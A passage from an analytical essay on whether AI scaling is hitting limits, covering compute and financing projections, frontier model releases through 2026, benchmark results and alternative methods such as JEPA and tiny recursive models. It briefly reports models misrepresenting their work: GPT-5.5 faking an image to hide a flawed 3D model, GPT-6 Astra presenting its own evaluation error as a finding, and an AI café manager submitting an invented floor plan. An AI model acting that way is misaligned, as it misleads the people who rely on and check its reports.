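| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 |

The shortage of data makes the later models larger. With unlimited data, the 2028 model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. The projection divides this shortfall equally between size and repetition, so the model is 2.1 times as large and trains on all the available data 2.1 times. This equal split is the projection's weakest assumption, because nobody has published results from a model that tested one near this scale.

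A model must also run fast enough to be practical, which limits its size. Chips must hold all its parameters in fast memory and read them repeatedly as it generates text, so a model spread over too many separate groups of chips becomes slow. In 2024, memory limited models that answered quickly to around a trillion parameters. By 2028, racks should have so much more linked memory that training compute limits model size more than memory does.

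Total parameters rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2028, while compute rises 15-fold, or almost fourfold a year. From 2028 to 2031, compute rises 11-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Even that slower growth assumes that one company has about 40 gigawatts of power at the end of 2030 and uses a little over a quarter of it for the training run. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that all AI data centres in the United States would have 30 gigawatts in 2030, so the last row is closer to an optimistic case than to a forecast.

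### Who pays

Colossus 2's estimated cost is $35.8 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 11 gigawatts in the last row would cost over $400 billion. No AI developer could pay that from its profits, so growth depends on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic has financed its growth. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme.

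About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected, ranks behind the rest for repayment, and pays 8.5%.

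Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic leases the space through a company called Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The deals are good evidence of this for the next year or two, particularly since investors agreed to much of the lending before Anthropic's revenue jumped to over $47 billion a year by May 2026, but they are weaker evidence about lending on a much larger scale. Only 13% of the TPU debt relies on Anthropic and the equipment alone. Guarantors back the rest, but they earn money from the same boom, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both them and the borrower. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which at the first deal's price would mean up to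 $700 billion of debt for equipment alone.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It made this claim when introducing a panel of executives from firms that rent out AI chips. These firms have to borrow heavily, so they notice a shortage of money early. The larger cloud companies are under strain too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If their spending then kept growing at its recent rate of 70% a year, it would reach almost $5 trillion in 2030, around 5% of the world's present output.

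### Efficiency doublings

Developers can also get more computation from the same power and money. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that they will have to. Lu distinguishes logical compute, the arithmetic that a scaling law counts, from the physical resources that supply it:

P × T = C/E

P is power, T is time, C is logical compute, and E is efficiency in operations per joule. If E never improves, halving the excess loss takes 87 times the energy. Now suppose that power stays constant and efficiency doubles β times a year. The compute accumulated after t years is

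C(t) = C₀·(1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β·ln 2))

where C₀ is one year's compute at the starting efficiency. Without any doublings this becomes C₀·(1 + t), so compute only adds up and no longer multiplies. With the exponent of 0.155, the formula gives these results.

| Efficiency doubles | Compute after 10 years, relative to C₀ | Fall in excess loss after 10 years | Years to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
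| Never | 11 | 31% | 86 |
| Every 2 years | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| Every 16 months | 347 | 60% | 7 |
| Every year | 1,477 | 68% | 6 |

If the doublings stopped, accumulated compute would keep growing. It would double in the first year, but the next doubling would take two years and the one after that four.

Lu's word "requires" is too strong for the past decade, when most of the growth came from buying more chips and power, but it is right for the coming decade. The energy efficiency of AI chips improved by only about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI, while training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Buying more chips and power cannot sustain that pace. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency by 28%, power use has to triple every year, and a training run that starts at 1 gigawatt would need more than the average output of all American power stations within six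 years.

Lu counts sparser architectures and better ways of routing tokens through a model as efficiency gains, along with better chips and software. Some of the required doublings could therefore come from what others would call a new method. On that reading, the argument supports the hypothesis that scaling eventually needs help from other methods, though Lu does not say which ones or promise that anyone will find them.

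### What a slowdown does for other methods

A new method is worth more when compute grows slowly. Suppose it has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a rival using the old method catches up in 1.4 years just by scaling. Catching up takes 2.5 years at 2.5-fold growth and almost nine years at 1.3-fold growth. A company can reasonably ignore a risky idea and order more chips while growth is rapid, but the same idea may be the cheapest way to improve once growth slows.

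This applies to methods that already save compute at today's scale. A slowdown has the opposite effect on a method that does better only with far more compute than developers use today. If it needs 100 times the compute of today's largest run, developers would reach that level in about three years if compute grows fivefold a year, five years at 2.5-fold, and over 17 at 1.3-fold. A slowdown would make diffusion training on repeated text less attractive in the meantime, because it needs a great deal of compute to overtake next-token prediction.

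Slower growth could also make new methods harder to find, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought calls this need for compute the best objection to the idea that AI systems doing AI research could accelerate progress without more hardware. A partial answer from Cunningham's group is that researchers short of compute would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs. Existing chips would also remain in use, and Epoch AI points out that even constant spending would enlarge the stock of compute for years. It adds that companies could keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

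## What the frontier models of 2023 to 2026 show

Companies short of chips have already had to choose between training a larger model and using the chips for something else. Their releases since GPT-4 in March 2023 show how those choices turned out. The releases don't isolate the effect of scale, because no company enlarges a model, keeps everything else the same and publishes the result.

For over two years, few of the leading models provided much evidence about the effects of scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the best models in that period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. Under the scaling law used earlier, tripling compute removes only about 16% of the excess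 loss.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their next models were disappointing. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI's Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini made slower progress than expected despite more data and processing power. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus fell behind schedule, and staff had expected more from a model of its size and cost.

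These sources were anonymous, and the Orion comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Orion's pretraining took only about ten times the compute of GPT-4's, as Gwern had suggested it might, while GPT-4's took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3's. With an exponent of 0.155, the step from GPT-4 to Orion should lower the loss by about a third as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI's staff also blamed the data, saying that pretraining Orion on text written by models had made it too much like earlier models. That suggests a shortage of good new text, and the scaling law could still hold.

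OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

A model can disappoint its developer and still improve as much as the scaling trend predicts. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated how scores rise with compute from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came out within eight months of each other, so their methods should differ little. tmychow then used the trend to predict the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, assuming a tenfold increase in compute, and GPT-4.5 met or exceeded the prediction.

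This makes it unlikely that scaling suddenly stopped working, but it is weaker evidence that returns to compute had held steady. OpenAI had two more years of improvements in methods and data to use in GPT-4.5, so the model should have beaten a trend based on compute alone. If it only matched the trend, returns to compute may have fallen somewhat.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

The next very large training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Training cost around $500 million, and xAI pretrained the model on more data than any earlier model, yet observers did not consider it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of CSET told the publication Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force" its way to a result without its rivals' better algorithms. Grok 4 is a poor test of scaling pretraining, since about half of its compute seems to have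 gone into RL. Companies also train their models differently, so comparing Grok 4 with a rival's model does not isolate the effect of scale.

GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation, but it very probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

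One explanation is that returns to pretraining had faded and OpenAI had stopped paying for more of it. Epoch AI prefers another, that RL was a cheaper way to improve performance further. RL still used so little compute that tripling it cost very little, and with the new reasoning methods, tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could now get the same performance by cutting pretraining to $20 million and still spending $2 million on later stages. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

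OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because, according to Epoch AI, RL on such a large model would have needed more experiments, training problems and time than OpenAI had while Anthropic was winning customers in coding. Chips were also scarce. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the previous generation's, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed the same chips to serve its users and run experiments.

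If returns to pretraining had faded, pretraining runs would stay small, but if RL was only temporarily a better use of compute, large runs would come back once RL also needed a lot of compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, since RL could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. It added that a lack of good text or training problems might prevent this. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027.

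### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, seemed to mark a return to large pretraining runs. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. After two years of steady progress, the score jumped. Anthropic calculated that growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on which model it treated as the start of the new trend.

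Anthropic's system card for Mythos attributes the gains the company could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. The card gives no details of that research, and Anthropic did not know whether the faster trend would continue. The company also did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so the explanation that Mythos was just bigger comes from outsiders.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that training Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, repeats a rumour that Mythos has about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous Opus models. On that figure, training Mythos would have taken about five times as much compute as Opus if the amount of text stayed the same, and about 25 times as much if the text grew in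 proportion. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic made generally available in June, cost twice as much per token as Opus. Price is another clue to training compute, but it also depends on what customers will pay.

Greenblatt's guess is plausible. If the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, they would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁷ by April 2026. If the guess is right, Mythos returned to the long-run trend in compute after a period in which the best models had fallen behind it.

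Later results also fit this account. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, scored in line with Anthropic's earlier trend. Over the two months between Mythos Preview and its successor, progress returned to roughly its earlier pace, even though Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos. Wiblin infers that each new largest pretraining run will bring a similar jump, followed by a return to the usual rate. Wiblin acknowledges that this inference rests on two data points two months apart. It is also compatible with Anthropic's statement, because human research may have made so large a model worth training.

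### GPT-6 and OpenAI's loss figures

Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 is hard to score. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figure for compute. The newsletter Latent Space describes Astra as OpenAI's first model from its Stargate data-centre programme and as "lightly looped", which suggests signals pass through some layers more than once. If so, OpenAI changed the architecture as well as the scale.

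Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models, before any RL, on internal code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

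*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the pretrained models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than the models released around it. Large gains began with GPT-5.3. People who thought in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were therefore right about most of OpenAI's products, but the stall was temporary. Sebastian Raschka (2026) also argues that pretraining has not plateaued, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The perplexity figures fit Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 better than the idea that returns had faded for good.

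With one recipe and steady growth in compute, a scaling law predicts that loss falls more and more slowly. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that compute jumped, the recipe improved, or both, so it doesn't show that OpenAI got there by scaling up the same recipe. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the research.

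Nobody outside the company can separate these causes, partly because the floor of this loss is unknown. Suppose the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.78 in 2026, roughly what the two lines imply. With an exponent of 0.155, achieving that through scale alone would take 2.5 times the compute if the floor were zero, 10 times if it were 0.5, and 27 times if it were 0.6. That exponent comes from general text and may not apply to code. Training on a larger share of code could also lower the loss without more scale. Mowshowitz notes that Ord, too, has raised the possibility that the acceleration is an artefact.

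In his post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ties particular abilities to particular losses. When the company gave its open mathematics problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to answer long-standing questions. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, which OpenAI would reach in about five months at the recent rate of improvement. This prediction is more specific than most claims for scale, but it would be hard to prove wrong because he does not name the abilities. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists limits of the measure that Pachocki concedes, including that long reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its loss.

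### Index scores and paid work

Epoch AI's index also kept rising through 2026. The next table combines readings from Epoch AI's September *Data Insights*, October newsletter and November reports.

| Model | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 166 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | above 166 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 174 |
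| GPT-6.2 Astra | | | about 174 |

The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would have taken about four months, but it came after only about two. However, the scores of existing models also rose. Fable 5.1 gained two points between September and October, and GPT-6 Astra gained three between September and November. New test results can change a model's score, and Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method on 4 November. An acceleration of a few points is therefore doubtful, especially given Lewis's objection to measuring distances on such a scale. The ranking is more reliable, and it shows no plateau, since new models kept beating old ones.

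The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic value. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

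When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by the middle of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The score rose to 16 times its original level in 13 months, and Anthropic's largest model did about twice as well as its smaller Opus model at both dates. That is what one would expect if size still helps. But scale was not the only change, because the evaluators also gave agents better software for the mid-2026 tests, including the ability to operate graphical programs directly. The score may also be entering the steep part of its S-curve.

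Human evaluators matter here because GPT-5.5's score came out almost three times too high when the researchers tried AI judges, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture while its actual 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the file to notice. This casts doubt on results that depend on AI judges. One such result is from OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-specified professional tasks, on which AI judges now prefer the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

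### Too many changes at once

Companies no longer publish the training compute of their best models, so nobody can plot these scores against scale. Training compute is also becoming harder to define, because developers can use a large model to write training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

Even with that number, its effect would be hard to isolate, because developers usually also change the data, the RL and the amount of reasoning per answer between one flagship and the next. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is priced lower than Fable 5.1 and writes up to 30% faster, so its higher scores are unlikely to come from a larger model. AI now also speeds up the work on methods. According to Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimates that it makes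 AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

Developers also choose which tests to publish and under what conditions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the model's best score from any level of reasoning effort, and it left many of the cells for Claude Fable 5.1 blank in its table. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* points out that Astra leads almost everywhere in OpenAI's charts, while the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 higher on its two main indices. On one of those indices, Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and Astra 61.2 in OpenAI's own table.

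The record still weakens one form of the ceiling claim, that larger models were about to stop improving when Orion disappointed in 2024. Pretraining loss and test scores have both improved a great deal since then. The record doesn't weaken the claim of diminishing returns, because spending rose so fast that each gain could easily have been very expensive. On shortages, the record shows that a lack of chips can delay a large run for a year or two, but not how much more scaling the supply of text can support.

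The claim that other methods overtake scaling beyond some limit remains mostly untested. The best models of 2026 appear to use more of both pretraining and RL, and none of these releases includes a comparison between the usual approach and a fundamentally different one at equal compute.

### Work that models still fail

Sutskever's version of the ceiling claim, that scores keep rising while an important ability stays missing, is harder to judge from benchmarks. In autumn 2025, many researchers argued that AI agents would need a new ability, such as learning continually on the job, before they could do serious work. Within two months, programmers were giving Claude Opus 4.5 whole projects. Wiblin sees no sign that anyone had solved continual learning in between, and thinks the best explanation is that more scale and RL had made each step reliable enough for long tasks to succeed. Existing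 methods thus overcame at least one supposed barrier.

Epoch AI has looked for remaining barriers by giving models its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

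Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

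In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee. The standard is demanding, and the test comes from a single small organisation. Hong and colleagues had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If testers drop each task once models master it, the test will keep showing failures however much the models improve.

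Models have had similar results when running whole businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them and sent the police an invented floor plan with an application for outdoor seating. After two months, the café had $2,000 left of its original $18,000. The shop also lost money, and the model running it did almost no long-term strategic planning. New cafés run by people often fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence about the models' ability to run a business.

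These results could mean either that models lack an ability or that they are gaining it slowly. To find out which, researchers would need to know whether models are improving more slowly at messy work than at well-defined work. Wiblin points out that no existing evaluation can measure this, because the two kinds of task have no common scale.

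## Methods proposed to replace the present recipe

Some researchers believe that models fail at messy work because the present recipe lacks something that more compute will not supply. Several have left large AI companies to build a replacement. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a split between those who blame the architecture of language models and those who blame the way developers train them. The strongest evidence for their view would be a method that beat the present recipe with the same compute on a broad task, not just the kind of problem it was designed for. None of the candidates described here has done that, although some do remarkably well for their size.

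### World models that leave out detail

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what generative models have to predict. A language model predicts exact words and a video generator predicts exact pixels, even though much of that detail is random or irrelevant. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. In simplified form, training reduces

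loss = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

E is the encoder, a network that turns raw data into a list of numbers. In a video of a robot arm, x is the footage so far, a is the arm's next movement, and y is the footage that follows. P is a second network, which predicts the encoding of y. To plan, a program uses P to predict the outcomes of many possible movements and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoding of the goal.

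A JEPA's encoder can learn to omit details that nobody can predict, such as where each leaf blowing about behind a robot will land. A model that predicts pixels still has to guess these details, and its unavoidable errors become part of its irreducible loss. But the encoder can also omit too much. If it turned every video into the same list of numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so developers have to add something to training to prevent this. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a JEPA has learned much, and only its performance on tasks can show whether it beats a language model.

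The best-known result comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Meta trained it on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, a small amount for a new skill. A robot using the model could pick up and move unfamiliar objects, with reported success rates of 65% to 80%. But so far this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks, according to the publication Transformer. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to cause and effect in general, so that a system could plan a company's entry into a new market as well as the movement of an arm.

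World models can also be built at large scale. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world". Language models, too, have had to form complex internal representations to predict text as well as they do. They may reach human-level ability before any alternative is ready.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think the main weakness of the present recipe is its data. They argue that text records what people have already worked out, while an agent that acts and observes the consequences can learn things people haven't, and gets more data for as long as it keeps acting.

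One way to learn from experience is temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. Leaving out a factor that discounts distant rewards, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + η·(r + V(s′) − V(s))

V(s) is the reward the agent still expects from situation s, r is the reward it receives on the next step, s′ is the situation it reaches, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, makes a move, and then estimates it at only 40%. With η at 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 58% without waiting for the game to end.

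The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models usually scores only the finished attempt, without a value function, which is a running estimate of how well the attempt is going. Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that a value function could indicate after a thousand steps that a model's approach was unpromising. He said a model could learn the same things without one, but more slowly. On his account, a value function would save compute but would not remove a limit on what models can learn.

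DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is the clearest demonstration of learning from experience. Starting from only the rules, it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest existing programs in all three. It used about 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games, so scale also contributed to its success. Self-play suits board games because one side usually wins, which gives even a beginner something to learn from. An agent that starts a programming job without pretraining gets no such feedback.

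Experience outside games is also slow to collect. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving model has covered over 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, whereas a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. The learner has the advantage of years of seeing and moving, but the comparison still shows that learning from experience can be very inefficient. A world model could help by letting an agent rehearse its actions before it tries them.

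AlphaZero's victories were in board games, so they don't show how its method compares with the present recipe on broad tasks such as general office work. Frontier developers have adopted part of AlphaZero's approach by using RL. The remaining disagreement is about how much human text an agent should learn from first.

### Systems that keep learning after release

Sutskever thinks the main flaw is that models generalise poorly from what they have learned. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Developers may widen the gap between test scores and practical ability by choosing RL problems that resemble public tests. That could explain why a model with excellent scores can fix one bug, introduce another, and then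 bring back the first.

People might learn efficiently only because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but doubts it for language, mathematics and coding. Since our distant ancestors didn't write programs, he infers that people have a better way of learning, which machines could in principle copy. Language is his weakest example, because people have been speaking for much longer than they have been doing algebra. The argument also doesn't show that the better method would need little computation, and Sutskever mentioned that neurons may do more of it than researchers think.

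He imagines a system like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job after starting it. He would not describe the method in public, so outsiders cannot test it.

Sara Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, wants a model's behaviour to change as soon as a user gives feedback. Hooker told The Indian Express that models stop improving once they are released, while people keep learning at work after they leave school. Ordinary training calculates how each parameter contributed to an error, which takes a lot of compute. The company is exploring ways to change parameters without that calculation, or to change only how the model chooses its words. It also wants to use less compute on easy questions than on hard ones.

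Training a network on new material tends to make it worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on old and new data together reduces the forgetting but takes a lot of computation, and Hooker concedes that continual learning today is mostly this kind of retraining. Letting an agent keep notes and read them later takes less computation, and it helped in ByteDance's experiments. Hooker objects that putting a long history into the prompt leaves the model itself unchanged.

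Neither Sutskever nor Hooker gave measurements comparing other methods with the present recipe. Hooker also said in early 2026 that the transformer architecture "is dead". OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since then, which makes the claim hard to defend unless the gains came largely from changing the architecture.

### ARC-AGI and very small networks

The alternatives can be compared with large models most directly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input, usually with two attempts. In one puzzle, the input has two panels separated by a grey column, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both panels.

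Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. Each puzzle has its own rule and needs almost no factual knowledge, so a model gains little from memorising the web. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, is designed to challenge reasoning models.

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. The HRM has a slow network for planning and a fast one for details, an arrangement inspired by the brain. It produces an answer, then feeds it back in and refines it several times.

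ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles and measured 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it found that repeated refinement contributed far more to the model's success than the two-speed design did. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same procedure, came within about five points of the model's score. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and a model that made up to eight passes scored twice as high as one that made only one.

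The HRM also needs to train on the demonstrations of the puzzles it will later solve. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it must have learned the rule for that code during training. It therefore cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training. When ARC Prize trained it on only the demonstrations from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, which means that most of its ability comes from fitting those particular puzzles.

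Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won the ARC Prize contest's first award for papers, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It uses one small network f in two ways:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated six times

y ← f(y, z)

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a two-layer network to improve its answer to a puzzle repeatedly. The network updates its intermediate work six times, then updates the answer once. It runs this sequence three times in each of up to 16 rounds, so signals pass through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers per round and 672 layers over all 16 rounds. With 7 million parameters, the TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%.

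Training the TRM took about three days on four H100 chips. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that is roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But the TRM can only do ARC puzzles, while xAI trained Grok 4 to do almost everything else as well, so the ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain.

A larger TRM was less accurate. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a version with two layers scored 87.4%, while one with four layers and fewer repetitions scored 79.5% for about the same compute. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting, because the training set contained only 1,000 distinct puzzles. That fits the evidence from training on scarce text, where any fixed amount of data has a best model size. The result isn't evidence that small networks are better when data is plentiful.

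Later tests also weakened the case for recursion. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the network reached most of its accuracy in the first recursion step. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points, and replacing the puzzle's identifying code with a blank or random one reduced the score to zero.

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of the same name from Pathway that does learn from the demonstrations as it sees them. The model stores what it reads in a changing memory, then works on the answer without writing out its reasoning. With 150 million parameters, it scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, scored 34.2% at about 11 times the cost after a price cut.

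The model's errors resemble those that critics find in large models. Engdahl and colleagues showed it how to sort two to four bars by height, then tested it on more bars. It was nearly perfect with five, but got 29 of 36 outputs right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a further test, adding one demonstration with eight bars raised its score on eight-bar problems from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model had partly learned the rule but didn't reliably extend it to longer cases.

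### Combining networks with symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, symbols or programs. On this view, networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable on cases unlike those in their training data, while a rule for addition works for any two numbers and a sorting program of a few lines handles eight items as easily as four.

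In most such systems, a network makes suggestions and a program works out their consequences or checks them. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, used a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a symbolic program to deduce what followed from them. On ARC-AGI, a system can check that a proposed rule reproduces all the demonstrations before applying it to the new grid.

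*PoTRE* (2026) describes a system in which several agents propose answers to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and a final agent tests them against the puzzle's demonstrations. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single agent solved 89 of 120 puzzles and the full system solved 94. With the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the total rose from 35 to 46. The full system solved 16% of the puzzles that the best single agent missed with Pro, and 13% with Flash, so the benefit persisted with the stronger model. The system used more compute because several agents worked on each puzzle, and it still relied mainly on the language model.

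Critics of Marcus usually reply that language models have learned to use symbols without a new architecture, because they write programs, run them and read the results. Marcus could fairly answer that a language model with a Python interpreter is already a hybrid. But AlphaGeometry succeeded in only one branch of mathematics, so it doesn't show that hybrids do better on broad tasks.

### Small and large models over time

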